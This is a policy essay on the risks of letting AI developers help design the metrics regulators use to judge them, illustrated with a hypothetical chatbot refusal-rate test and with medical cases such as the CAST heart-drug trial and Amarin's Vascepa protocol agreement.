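# Risks of letting AI developers co-design the metrics by which regulators judge them

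## What does it mean for a company to help design its own test?

Regulators often judge a product by a metric, a measurement with a pass mark, such as a crash-test score for a car, a limit on lead in drinking water, or the result of a clinical trial for a drug. Artificial intelligence has few settled metrics, and many of the people who know how to build them work for the companies that regulators oversee. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that regulators in many jurisdictions require companies to evaluate their AI systems but do not specify benchmarks, metrics or methods, leaving the technical detail to industry practice. An AI developer that supplies this detail is helping to design the test that regulators will use to judge it.

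Co-design means that the regulated company helps choose the harm covered, the measure, the pass mark or the test procedure. This can help because the company knows its product better than anyone, and a regulator working alone may pick a measure that is useless or impossible to carry out. But the company also has a financial stake in the result, and the two sides may agree on a measure that improves without any reduction in the harm. Medicine is the obvious place to look for evidence, because drug companies and regulators have bargained for decades over what trials should measure. The results include both successes and disasters. One family of heart drugs, for example, did well on the accepted measure but raised the death rate.

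### Five decisions inside a metric

Any regulatory metric requires five decisions: which harm it covers, what the testers measure, what the pass mark is, who runs the test, and who reads the result. Suppose a regulator wants to prevent injuries from a chatbot's advice. It measures how often the chatbot refuses to answer a set of 500 dangerous questions and sets the pass mark at 99%, or 495 refusals.

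"Injury from advice" is less definite than it sounds, because someone has to decide which cases count. It might include a man who takes the wrong dose of a painkiller, a woman who rewires a socket on bad instructions, and a patient who stays at home because the chatbot was reassuring. It might also include people who are harmed because the chatbot refused to explain how to stop a wound bleeding. A developer that persuades the regulator to count only errors about drug doses removes most of the ways to fail without changing the 99% figure.

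The regulator counts refusals because injuries are hard to count. They happen in private, sometimes weeks later, and hospitals do not record a chatbot's part in them. The result therefore depends heavily on who writes the 500 prompts. An obviously dangerous question is easy to refuse. A tired parent who asks, five messages into a conversation, whether to double a child's dose is a harder case, and probably a more common one. Counting refusals would also give a score of 100% to a chatbot that refuses everything, even though it would help nobody.

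If users ask the chatbot 200,000 such questions each week, a 1% failure rate means it answers 2,000 of them, even though the pass mark looks strict. The refusal rate doesn't measure how many of those answers lead to an injury. The developer is likely to know its current model's score before the regulator does. If that score is 98.6%, setting the pass mark at 99% instead of 98% would stop the product from launching, and the regulator may not know this.

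Who runs the test matters because a developer can repeat it privately and report only the best score. Suppose a chatbot answers 2% of dangerous questions over the long run, twice the permitted rate. It has roughly a 6.5% chance of passing by luck on one random set of 500 prompts. If the developer privately draws ten such sets and submits the best score, the chance rises to about 49%. A regulator can prevent this by running the test itself. It can also stop the developer from training the chatbot on the test questions by using a held-out test, whose contents the developer has not seen. Even then, an outside tester needs the developer's cooperation, since, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out, developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form.

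Finally, someone has to interpret the results. If the chatbot answers a question about doses with a paragraph of warnings and then the dose, that person must decide whether the reply counts as a refusal. Suppose 492 of 500 replies are clear refusals and the other eight are mixed like this one. The chatbot fails with 98.4% if none of the eight count as refusals, but passes with 99% if three do. Whoever interprets the results also decides whether a pass leads to permission to sell, permission with conditions, or another test in six months.

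The risk depends on which of these decisions a company helps make, not just on whether it was involved. If the developer writes the prompts and a government laboratory runs them and grades the replies, the prompts may be too easy, but the developer can't hide bad runs. If the regulator writes the prompts and the developer runs them in-house, the main risk is that the developer will hide bad runs.

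### How medicine divides the decisions

The standard test of a drug is the randomised placebo-controlled trial. Researchers recruit patients with the condition and randomly assign each one to take either the drug or a placebo, an inert pill that looks the same. Random assignment should make the two groups alike in age, severity of illness and everything else, apart from chance differences. If the groups' outcomes then differ by more than chance can explain, the drug is probably the cause. Usually neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking which pill, so that hope does not bias what they report.

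A trial's endpoint is the outcome that determines its result. According to the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary from two US health agencies, a precise definition of an endpoint specifies the type of assessment, its timing, the tools used and, where necessary, how to combine several assessments of one patient. A hard endpoint is an outcome that matters in itself, such as death. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that stands in for such an outcome because it is quicker or cheaper to obtain. OMERACT's *Surrogate Endpoint*, an entry in another medical glossary, gives the example of blood pressure, which stands in for strokes and heart attacks. Blood pressure can change within weeks, whereas a trial that waits for strokes may need years and thousands of patients.

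The working group grades surrogates by how much evidence supports them. A validated surrogate has strong clinical evidence that an effect on it predicts a specific benefit to patients. A "reasonably likely" surrogate has a good biological or epidemiological argument but not enough clinical data. A candidate is still under evaluation. A good argument alone can mislead, as two drugs cited in the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Health Journalism Glossary* show. Tredaptive raised "good" cholesterol and lowered "bad" cholesterol, but did not prevent heart attacks or strokes in a large trial. Avastin delayed the progression of advanced breast cancer but did not lengthen lives, and the US regulator revoked its approval for that use. The chatbot's refusal rate is also a surrogate, and a candidate at best, since nobody in the example has checked whether chatbots with higher refusal rates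 injure fewer people.

The US drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), mostly does not test drugs itself. According to the FDA's *Development & Approval Process*, the company that develops a drug and seeks its approval (the sponsor) must test it and submit the evidence, which a team of agency physicians, statisticians, chemists and other scientists then reviews. Approval means that the agency judges the benefits to outweigh the known and potential risks for the intended patients. Sponsors must coordinate with the FDA on trial design and the analysis of results, and they pay fees that help fund the agency's work, according to Friends of Cancer Research's *drug approval process*. The sponsor therefore helps choose the measure and runs the test, but the FDA makes the final judgment.

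The FDA also decides how much evidence a drug needs to pass, and it can change that requirement. It has generally expected two well-designed trials, so that one lucky result is not enough. Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* that the agency's leaders had announced in a medical journal in February 2026 that one trial would be the default. By July a new acting commissioner was retreating from policies his predecessor had issued in journal articles, according to RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles*, which leaves the one-trial default in doubt.

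Since 1992, the FDA has offered a faster route, called accelerated approval, for drugs that treat serious or life-threatening diseases. It approves a drug based on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, and requires the sponsor to run further trials to confirm that benefit. If those trials fail, the agency may withdraw the approval. Many HIV drugs reached the market this way and changed the course of treatment, so relying on a surrogate with incomplete support is not always a mistake.

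The FDA sometimes asks outside advisory committees to help it evaluate evidence. These committees include physicians, researchers, biostatisticians, patient advocates and consumer representatives, and they make independent recommendations (FDA, 2026). The agency need not follow their advice, and it consults them less often than it used to. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees* reports that 55% of approved drugs went to a committee in 2010 and 6% in 2021. *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* (McKenzie, 2026) cites figures from the investment bank Jefferies showing that the FDA went against three of only seven committee recommendations in 2025, or 43%, compared with 16% over the previous five years, though seven is a small sample from which to infer a trend. The committees are also not fully independent of industry.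 *Patient and Consumer Reps on FDA Advisory Committees* (Millman, 2026) describes a study that found frequent ties between those representatives and groups that drug companies fund. A committee that reviews a finished trial also meets too late to choose the trial's endpoint.

### Consultation, self-certification and capture

Co-design is easy to confuse with three other things. One is consultation, in which a company gives its opinion and the regulator decides. US agencies do this through notice and comment, in which an agency publishes a draft rule, accepts comments from anyone, and issues the final rule with its responses. A chatbot developer that comments that 99% is too high is taking part in consultation, but if it negotiates with the regulator and they agree on 98%, that is co-design. The distinction is less clear in practice, because a regulator without its own expertise may adopt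 whatever the best-informed comment proposes.

Self-certification comes at the other end of the process, when a company declares that its own product meets the standard, whoever wrote it. Many nonprescription drugs in the United States are sold roughly this way. The FDA publishes documents listing acceptable ingredients, doses and labels, which its *How Drugs are Developed and Approved* likens to a "recipe book". A company whose product conforms to them may sell it without prior approval.

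AI rules rely heavily on companies to assess themselves. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 136 provisions in places that include the United Arab Emirates, Nigeria and Kenya. Ninety provide for self-assessment and thirty allow assessment by an independent third party, with some counted in both groups because they offer a choice. The jurisdictions also specified types of evaluation more often than thresholds. A developer that assesses itself under a rule with no threshold has to decide for itself what counts as passing, which makes self-certification very close to co-design.

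Regulatory capture is different because it depends on outcomes. Loosely, it means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, give a stricter definition, under which a policy outcome must go against the public interest and result from industry influence on policymakers. A good rule that companies helped to write does not meet this definition, and neither does a bad rule that no company sought. In the classic theory, from 1971, established firms sought strict rules to keep newcomers out; the 2024 definition also covers firms that get rules weakened. Under this definition, co-design might lead to capture, but it is not evidence that capture has happened.

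In early 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts in government, research and civil society about how AI companies were influencing US policy. Agenda-setting came up in 15 of them, more than direct advocacy (13), influence through academia (10) or control of information (9). Agenda-setting means steering which problems policymakers attend to and how they frame them, and it can include determining the metrics for harm prevention, equity or system safety. One complaint was that companies treat demographic variety in generated text and images as "the holy grail" of AI ethics, when it is not even a sliver of the problems AI is creating. Another was that arguing with a company over its own technical measures is like arguing with an army over its own statistics, because the army has more of them and can always produce others.

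This testimony is useful, but it is weaker evidence about metrics than the headline figure suggests. The 15 interviews concern agenda-setting in general, which includes talk of an arms race with China and of regulation killing innovation, and Wei and colleagues give no separate count for metrics. They invited nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. Many interviewees worried about the level of industry influence, but most did not think US policy on general-purpose AI had already been captured.

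Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, worked from news reports instead. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances in 100 articles. Of these mechanisms, the closest to co-design are companies' direct involvement in rule-making, and standard-setting by industry consortia or dominant firms. The total depends on the choice of articles and on the labellers' judgment. Twenty-five articles came from a collection the researchers had assembled for its relevance to the subject; the other 75 were Reuters stories from around the AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Two people labelled each article independently. Their initial labels matched exactly for 21 articles and did not overlap at all for 35; they then discussed their differences and agreed on final labels. Birhane and colleagues do not claim that the mechanisms caused any regulatory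 outcome, so by the stricter two-part definition the 249 instances are reports of influence, some of which may have led to capture.

The ten most common mechanisms, which make up half the instances, all involve public narratives, evasion of existing law, or direct pressure on officials, such as lobbying. Rule-making and standard-setting are not among them. That could mean companies seldom exert influence that way, though it may only reflect what makes the news, since a Reuters reporter has little reason to write about who chose the 500 prompts in a test.

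## How did heart drugs pass their test and raise the death rate?

In the late 1980s, American doctors widely prescribed two heart drugs, encainide and flecainide, to suppress extra heartbeats. Many cardiologists believed these heartbeats could trigger sudden death in people who had survived a heart attack. The drugs did suppress them, which was the accepted measure of success. The US government then paid for a trial that counted deaths instead, and more than twice as many patients died on the drugs as on placebo.

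### Why doctors wanted to suppress extra beats

A heart attack damages heart muscle, and the damaged heart often produces extra beats that come early. Many patients never feel them, but doctors can count them with a Holter monitor, a portable recorder worn for about a day. By the early 1980s researchers had found that survivors with many extra beats were more likely to die suddenly. Washington University in St. Louis' trial record, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Pilot Study (CAPS)*, cites epidemiological studies in which the beats seemed to add to the risk independently of the damage, rather than only being a sign of it.

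In the US National Institutes of Health's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018), Mike Lauer, a cardiologist and deputy director there, describes the reasoning that followed. Patients with extra heartbeats had a higher risk of sudden death, and the drugs suppressed extra beats, so the drugs were expected to lower that risk. The reasoning is flawed because a drug that suppresses extra beats may also affect the heart in other ways.

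There was already some reason for doubt. Testing Treatments' *Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack* describes a 1983 review of the existing trials, which found no evidence that such drugs reduced deaths. This was only weak evidence against them, since the trials were designed to measure heart rhythm. Beta blockers, another class of heart drug, did help heart attack survivors live longer, but according to Maloney (1989), *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, that benefit apparently had nothing to do with suppressing extra beats.

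In 1982 the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a government research funder, began a pilot study to see whether a large trial of the theory was feasible. According to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmic Pilot Study* (2010), 502 recent heart attack survivors took one of four drugs or a placebo for a year. A drug counted as effective if it cut a patient's extra beats by at least 70% and runs of consecutive extra beats by at least 90%. Flecainide met this standard in 83% of patients, and encainide also clearly beat placebo. But 37% of patients on placebo met it too, probably because the number of extra beats varies a lot without treatment.

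The placebo group also showed how hard it would be for an ordinary doctor to notice a dangerous drug. Within a year, 19% of these patients had a serious event, such as death or heart failure, that a doctor could have blamed on a drug if they had been taking one. Likewise, a doctor whose patient died on flecainide could reasonably have blamed the patient's earlier heart attack. Only comparing death rates in large groups could distinguish deaths caused by the drug from deaths caused by heart disease, and the researchers had not designed the pilot to do that.

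### What the FDA's advisers accepted

Riker, a subsidiary of 3M, won FDA approval for flecainide in 1985, and Bristol-Myers won approval for encainide in December 1986, without waiting for a trial that counted deaths. The agency's Cardio-Renal Drugs Advisory Committee considered both drugs before approval. It recommended flecainide for "symptomatic ventricular arrhythmias", according to *Riker's Tambocor (flecainide)*, an item in the drug-industry newsletter Pink Sheet. That phrase covers any disturbance of rhythm in the heart's lower chambers that a patient can feel, including many that are not dangerous.

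The committee unanimously recommended encainide for the same broad use. It relied on four trials with about 450 patients in total, according to Pink Sheet's *B-M's ENKAID SHOULD BE APPROVED FOR SYMPTOMATIC VENTRICULAR ARRHYTHMIAS*. In one, 125 patients took one of three doses or a placebo for two weeks. By day 14, the median number of extra beats had fallen by 86% on the highest dose and risen by 11% on placebo. This was good evidence that encainide suppresses extra beats, but a two-week trial of 125 people cannot show whether a drug changes the death rate.

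The committee examined the evidence carefully. Bristol-Myers also wanted approval for malignant arrhythmias, which can kill within minutes, and submitted data on 463 emergency patients. The members found the data insufficient because only 18 of those patients had a malignant arrhythmia and Holter recordings from both before and after treatment. They checked whether encainide suppressed abnormal rhythms in each group of patients, but they seem to have assumed that suppressing them was worthwhile.

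The broad approval was for patients with symptoms, so the count of extra beats was officially a proxy for how patients felt. Many doctors also took it as a proxy for survival. Even the link to symptoms lacked evidence. Robert Temple, a senior FDA official, told the committee in November 1988 that "Current drugs have no symptomatic data", according to Pink Sheet's *CIBA-GEIGY's LOPRESSOR ANTI-ARRHYTHMIC DATA*. At that meeting, the committee voted six to one against approving beta blockers for extra beats without evidence on symptoms.

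They also voted 8–0 for indecainide, a drug in the same class as flecainide, even for benign extra beats. Pink Sheet's *LILLY's DECABID (INDECAINIDE) SHOULD BE APPROVED* quotes a member who was impressed to see palpitations reduced for the first time. The committee was moving towards a better endpoint, but a drug can relieve palpitations and still shorten life.

Marketing greatly increased the number of people at risk. In early 1987 Bristol-Myers asked the FDA to review a sales brochure that presented encainide as an improvement on quinidine, an older drug. An FDA medical officer called it "totally unbalanced and unacceptable", according to documents that a congressional subcommittee later released and the Pink Sheet described. When the company asked what would happen if it went ahead anyway, an official said the agency could seize the drug, then conceded that this was unlikely. The company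 added a new first page and ran the campaign largely unchanged. Temple later testified that the FDA was in a weak position because it had approved the use that it thought the companies overemphasised.

Doctors wrote 586,000 prescriptions for the two drugs in 1987 and 790,000 in 1988, according to Pink Sheet's *BRISTOL-MYERS' ENKAID, RIKER's TAMBOCOR WILL BE INDICATED ONLY FOR LIFE-THREATENING ARRHYTHMIAS*. By April 1989, about 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other.

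### The trial that counted deaths

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began enrolling patients in June 1987, with money from the same public institute that had run the pilot. It was to include 4,400 patients at 27 centres. Lauer recalls that many doctors thought such a trial unethical because some patients would have to go without drugs that the doctors believed obviously worked.

CAST recruited people who had survived a heart attack, had at least six extra beats an hour, and felt mild symptoms or none. In a run-in period before randomisation, doctors gave each patient an active drug and adjusted it to reduce the extra beats. According to the institute's summary, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, patients could enter the main trial if their extra beats fell by at least 80% and runs of them by at least 90%. Of the 2,309 patients who started the run-in, 1,727 met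 this standard. The researchers then randomly assigned these patients to continue on a drug that had suppressed their extra beats or to switch to placebo.

This design excluded patients whose extra beats the drugs could not suppress or who could not tolerate the drugs. If suppressing extra beats saved lives, it should have done so in the patients who remained.

The planned statistical test was designed to detect only a benefit. Gøtzsche, Smith and Rennie attribute this to cardiologists who could not imagine that the treatment might do harm. *Data Monitoring in Clinical Trials* gives the more practical explanation that proving harm was not the trial's main purpose, and that a monitoring board would probably stop a trial before harm was proved. CAST's independent monitoring board did recommend stopping encainide and flecainide in April 1989, less than two years into the trial. Thomas Bigger,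 who chaired the trial's steering committee, said in the Los Angeles Times' *2 Heart Drugs Are Withdrawn After Death Rate Rises* that he was "truly stunned and shocked".

After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). That is about one extra death for every 22 patients treated. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) estimated that patients on the drugs died at 2.5 times the rate of those on placebo. Even the low end of the 95% confidence interval (1.6 to 4.5) implied a death rate 60% higher. The relative difference was larger for the events the drugs were supposed to prevent. Thirty-three patients on the drugs died from an arrhythmia or survived a cardiac arrest, compared with nine on placebo.

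The final analysis raised the counts slightly, to 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo (Journal Watch, 1991), so the death rate was about 2.4 times as high on the drugs. The trial did not establish how the drugs killed people. Maloney discusses one possibility, that a drug can turn harmless extra beats into a lethal rhythm, a danger doctors already recognised in some patients.

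The third drug, moricizine, had suppressed extra beats less well in the pilot, but it had shown no sign of harm when the other two were stopped. The researchers continued testing it in a revised trial, CAST-II. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) lists several changes to the design. The researchers recruited patients at greater risk of serious arrhythmias, allowed a higher dose, and added a placebo group to the early period in which doctors adjusted the drug. Everyone in CAST had taken an active drug during that period, so the trial had no comparison group that could have revealed whether a drug was killing patients in those first days.

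CAST-II found excess deaths in the first two weeks on moricizine. The researchers stopped the trial early, partly because of these deaths and partly because a long-term benefit had become unlikely. In the long-term phase, 49 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest because of an arrhythmia, compared with 42 on placebo, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010). Chance could easily explain that difference, so the long-term result is only weak evidence of harm, but it doesn't support the idea that suppressing extra beats saves lives.

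In April 1989 the FDA restricted encainide and flecainide to life-threatening arrhythmias. That October its advisory committee voted 7–3 to apply the same limit to two newer drugs, including indecainide, as Pink Sheet's *LILLY DECABID AND KNOLL RYTHMOL USE SHOULD BE LIMITED TO LIFE-THREATENING ARRHYTHMIAS* reported. The committee also wanted the labels of older drugs to state that no antiarrhythmic drug had been shown to reduce deaths.

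Bristol-Myers withdrew encainide from general sale in December 1991. Flecainide, which CAST had tested only in heart attack survivors, stayed on the market. The FDA later approved it for some other rhythm disorders in people without structural heart disease, according to Pink Sheet's *3M's TAMBOCOR GETS NEW INDICATIONS FOR TACHYCARDIA AND FIBRILLATION/FLUTTER*. When the FDA wrote its rule on "reasonably likely" surrogates, it called CAST perhaps the most noteworthy case of a surrogate that had failed.

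### How many people died outside the trial?

In CAST's final count, 37 more patients died on the drugs than on placebo. The toll among the hundreds of thousands of people who took them outside the trial is much less certain. At a congressional hearing in April 1991, Representative Ted Weiss cited an estimate that up to 3,000 patients with non-life-threatening arrhythmias had died while taking encainide or flecainide. The estimate came from an informal survey of cardiologists, who had no reliable way to tell which deaths the drugs had caused.

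Thomas Moore's *Deadly Medicine* (1995) put the toll far higher. *Impact of the Food and Drug Administration Approval of Flecainide and Encainide* (Anderson, Pratt and colleagues, 1997) quotes his claim that "more than 50,000 persons died from taking antiarrhythmic drugs" over two years. This figure is for antiarrhythmic drugs in general, so it isn't directly comparable with the 3,000. Gøtzsche and colleagues give about 50,000 deaths every year, twice Moore's rate.

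If all 200,000 people taking the drugs in 1989 had faced the excess risk seen in CAST, the drugs would have killed about 9,300 of them in ten months, or roughly 11,000 a year. But many of them differed from the patients in CAST. Some had never had a heart attack, and others had life-threatening arrhythmias, for which the drugs might have done more good than harm.

Anderson and colleagues tested the larger claims against national statistics. They fitted a straight line to the US death rate from coronary artery disease between 1982 and 1991, then looked for a rise above that line while sales of the new drugs were high. The rate was 126 per 100,000 people in 1985, before flecainide reached the market. It fell to 114 in 1987 and 110 in 1988, when sales peaked, and to 103 in 1990, after doctors had largely abandoned the drugs. They found no such rise, and the confidence intervals excluded an extra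 6,000 to 25,000 deaths a year.

This is good evidence that encainide and flecainide did not add tens of thousands of deaths to the national total, but it can't confirm or rule out the figure of 3,000. Heart attacks were killing more than 500,000 Americans a year, so 3,000 extra deaths over about three years would have raised the total by only 0.2%, far too little for the method to detect.

The method also detects only changes in the death rate. Sales of the wider class of antiarrhythmic drugs fell slightly in the two years before CAST reported, which suggests that the new drugs mostly replaced older ones. If the older drugs were equally dangerous, switching patients to the new ones would not have changed the death rate, however many people the whole class was killing. Part of Moore's broader claim could therefore still be true, though he would need other evidence for it.

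Craig Pratt, one of the study's four authors, had chaired the FDA's advisory committee when it voted for indecainide in 1988. He therefore had a stake in the study's conclusion, but anyone can check the national death rates.

### Who chose the measure?

The evidence suggests that the companies, the cardiologists and the FDA all believed in counting extra beats as a measure. CAST is therefore a less clear warning about co-design than it would be if the companies had talked a reluctant agency into using it. In the mid-1980s the Pink Sheet covered a workshop on how to test antiarrhythmic drugs, held by the FDA, the National Institutes of Health and Vanderbilt University. Philip Podrid of Harvard called Holter monitoring a standard method for finding out whether a new drug worked in patients whose arrhythmias were not immediately lethal. He thought it might also help predict whether a drug would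 prevent sudden death. Temple wanted companies to add a second test, in which doctors stimulate the heart electrically, partly because so many practising doctors thought it relevant.

The public institute's pilot study is stronger evidence because the institute had no drug to sell. The study also judged drugs by how well they suppressed extra beats, though it was preparing for a trial that would count deaths.

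The companies benefited from a measure that could give an answer within two weeks. But the Pink Sheet's reports of the committee's meetings on the two drugs describe outside experts who accepted the count of extra beats as evidence that a drug worked. The reports describe no bargaining over whether to use that count.

Some critics blame company pressure. Gøtzsche and colleagues write that the FDA had serious safety concerns and gave in to the companies. Weiss said his hearing had shown that FDA scientists knew the risks of encainide outweighed its benefits, according to Pink Sheet's *BRISTOL-MYERS SQUIBB PHASING OUT ENKAID*. The documents about the sales brochure show that the company pressed ahead despite the agency's objections, which probably exposed more patients to the drug. But that dispute began after approval and concerned how the company promoted encainide.

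CAST therefore shows the danger of relying on a surrogate that nobody has tested against deaths, but it does not by itself show that negotiating endpoints with companies does harm. The FDA would probably have chosen to count extra beats even if it had discussed endpoints with leading cardiologists instead of Riker or Bristol-Myers.

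## What happens when a regulator agrees the endpoint with the sponsor?

Under a 1997 US law, a drug company planning a major trial can ask the FDA to agree in writing, before the first patient enrols, on what the trial will measure and how. The FDA calls this a special protocol assessment. Amarin, a small Irish drug company, obtained one for a fish-oil drug in 2009. The drug met the agreed endpoint, but the FDA still refused to approve it for the use Amarin wanted.

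### How a special protocol assessment works

The sponsor usually meets FDA staff first, after its mid-stage trials. It then submits the full trial plan (the protocol) with a list of specific questions, and justifies its choice of endpoints, patients, dose, comparison treatment and statistical analysis. According to FDA's guidance for companies, *Special Protocol Assessment* (2018), staff should reply within 45 days. They rely mainly on information from the sponsor, along with the agency's own policies and public research. They may ask an advisory committee for help, but generally not in public.

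If the two sides agree, the FDA confirms in a letter that the critical parts of the design are good enough to support an approval. The letter sets the measure, the pass mark and much of the procedure. The FDA still judges the application as a whole, so an agreement does not guarantee approval even if the trial succeeds. A sponsor that fails to get an agreement can still run the trial, but the FDA may later find the design inadequate.

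Once the trial has begun, neither side can change the agreement alone, but the director of the responsible FDA division may rescind it after identifying a "substantial scientific issue essential to determining the safety or effectiveness" of the drug. For example, new data might cast doubt on whether the endpoint matters to patients, or reveal a danger in drugs of the same type. The FDA can also rescind the agreement if the sponsor supplied false information or left out relevant facts, which is an important safeguard because the staff depend heavily on the sponsor's submission. The director must give reasons in writing and offer a meeting, and the sponsor can appeal.

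A binding agreement lets the sponsor spend years on a trial without worrying that a new reviewer will prefer a different measure, and it lets the FDA hold the sponsor to an endpoint chosen before anyone has seen the results. But the FDA also commits itself to an endpoint that reflects what scientists believe when it signs.

The FDA rarely rescinds its agreements with sponsors. Its guidance reports more than 1,000 agreements up to 2016, of which it rescinded fewer than 1%. *Declaration of Curtis Rosebraugh* (2015), sworn evidence from a senior FDA official, gives ten rescissions out of about 1,000 agreements over seven years. The FDA credits its careful reviews for the low number. The number may also be low because bad endpoints are hard to detect. The FDA has no grounds to reconsider until somebody runs a large trial with a hard endpoint, often of another company's drug.

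### Amarin's agreement on triglycerides

Triglycerides are fats in the blood, and people with high levels have more heart attacks and strokes. Amarin's drug, Vascepa, is a purified omega-3 fatty acid that lowers them. In 2012 the FDA approved it for people with very high levels (at least 500 milligrams per decilitre), mainly to prevent inflammation of the pancreas. Amarin also wanted to sell it for preventing heart attacks and strokes in a much larger group, people with levels between 200 and 499 who were already taking statins, the standard cholesterol-lowering drugs.

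Under the July 2009 agreement, Amarin had to show only that Vascepa lowered triglycerides in these patients. *An Uninformative Truth* (Hey and Kesselheim, 2016) explains the reasoning. Statins lower LDL ("bad") cholesterol and prevent heart attacks, so it seemed reasonable to expect that drugs that improved other blood fats would prevent heart attacks too. Hey and Kesselheim think this was a fair inference at the time, though it relied on an analogy with a different class of drug acting on a different fat.

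Amarin's trial, ANCHOR, enrolled 702 patients and measured their triglycerides after 12 weeks. The median level fell by 21.5% relative to placebo on the higher dose and by 10.1% on the lower dose, according to Tarius' *Background Analysis*. Amarin had met the agreed endpoint. It applied for approval in February 2013, after enrolling half the patients for REDUCE-IT, a second, much larger trial that would count heart attacks, strokes and similar events. The FDA had required that enrolment before Amarin could apply.

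By then, three trials had undermined the case for the surrogate. Each added another drug to a statin and counted cardiovascular events. ACCORD-Lipid tested fenofibrate and reported in March 2010. AIM-HIGH tested niacin in 3,414 patients and stopped early for lack of benefit; its results appeared in December 2011. HPS2-THRIVE tested a niacin product in 25,673 patients and reported in March 2013. Each drug lowered triglycerides, but none significantly reduced cardiovascular events.

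The FDA did not act on the first of these results, which came eight months after it had signed the agreement. In May 2011 it asked an advisory committee what to do about Trilipix, a close relative of fenofibrate that it had approved for use with statins. Six members voted to keep that use but add the trial's findings to the label, four to withdraw the use, and three to leave the label alone. The agency sided with the six, partly because the two niacin trials were still running. That was a defensible reading of a single disappointing trial, but in the meantime Amarin was spending money on an endpoint that the FDA might stop accepting.

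On 16 October 2013 the FDA asked its advisers whether to approve Vascepa for the larger group before REDUCE-IT finished. They voted nine to two against. As NEJM's *FDA Advisory Panel* (2013) reported that day, the panel accepted that the drug lowered triglycerides but not that this would help patients. One member, Ellen Seely, worried that the standard might now be too high for small companies to meet. She was somewhat reassured that doctors could already prescribe Vascepa for these patients, even though the FDA had not approved that use.

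The FDA rescinded the agreement later that month. It no longer considered a change in triglycerides enough to "establish the effectiveness" of a drug for reducing cardiovascular risk in such patients, according to BioCentury's *FDA says Amarin's ANCHOR endpoint no longer sufficient* (2013). Amarin asked the division to reconsider and then appealed to two higher levels of the agency, but all of these attempts failed. In April 2015 the FDA formally declined to approve the new use. It applied the same reasoning to Amarin's competitors, as Rosebraugh describes, and removed use with statins from the labels of Trilipix and the niacin drug Niaspan.

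Amarin sued for the right to tell doctors about its evidence anyway, and in August 2015 a federal court agreed that it could make truthful and non-misleading claims. The company argued that Vascepa was different from niacin and fenofibrate, so their failures did not count against it. Hey and Kesselheim object that Amarin relied on evidence from statins when that helped, so results from other classes of drug could also count against the surrogate.

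### The drug worked anyway

The REDUCE-IT trial followed 8,179 patients on statins who had raised triglycerides and either cardiovascular disease or diabetes with other risk factors. Half took Vascepa and half took a mineral oil placebo. Over a median of 4.9 years, 17.2% of the Vascepa group and 22.0% of the placebo group died of cardiovascular causes, had a heart attack or stroke, had a procedure to reopen a blocked artery, or were admitted to hospital for unstable chest pain. Health Canada's *Regulatory Decision Summary for Vascepa* gives a hazard ratio of 0.75 (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 0.83), meaning events occurred at about three-quarters of the placebo rate. The relative reduction was almost the same for cardiovascular death, heart attack and stroke alone (11.2% against 14.8%).

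For every 1,000 patients who took Vascepa instead of the placebo, about 48 fewer had one of the listed events. About 13 more developed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and about 19 more had some kind of bleeding. In November 2019 the FDA's advisers voted 16–0 to approve Vascepa for reducing cardiovascular risk, and the agency approved it for that use in December.

Lower triglycerides don't seem to be the main reason. They fell by about 20% relative to placebo, but the REDUCE-IT researchers found no correlation between a patient's triglyceride response and the reduction in events. JELIS, an earlier Japanese trial of a similar drug, suggests the same. Its 18,645 patients took a statin with or without the drug (Amarin, 2018). Those who took the drug had 19% fewer major coronary events, although their triglycerides were only 5% lower. JELIS had no placebo and everyone knew who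 was taking the drug, so its result is less reliable than a blinded trial's.

In a later trial, PROMINENT, pemafibrate lowered triglycerides, the surrogate, in patients on statins but did not reduce cardiovascular events. Björnson and Adiels (2026), in *Triglyceride-Rich Lipoproteins and ASCVD*, still think that the particles that carry triglycerides help cause heart disease, because people born with certain gene variants that lower levels of these particles have less of the disease. They point out that pemafibrate also raised LDL cholesterol, and that a drug started late in life may not reproduce the effect of decades of lower levels. Triglycerides may therefore be a clue to the cause of heart disease and still be a poor measure of whether a drug prevents it.

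Rescinding the 2009 agreement looks right on the evidence the FDA had, even though honouring it would have brought an effective drug to more patients six years earlier. The FDA would have approved Vascepa for a reason that was probably wrong and that applied equally to niacin and fenofibrate, which had failed to help similar patients. In 2013 nobody could tell from triglycerides whether Vascepa would help these patients or fail as those drugs had.

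How well Vascepa works is also disputed, because of the placebo, another part of the design that the FDA had agreed to. Amarin chose mineral oil because it resembles Vascepa in colour and consistency, and says the FDA accepted it in the protocol agreements for all three of its Vascepa trials. In ANCHOR, LDL cholesterol rose by 9% in the placebo group, which made the advisers wonder in 2013 whether the oil was inert. It might, for example, stop the body from absorbing statins properly. If the oil harmed patients, Vascepa would look better than it was. By the time the advisers met, more than 6,000 patients had enrolled in REDUCE-IT, which used the same placebo.

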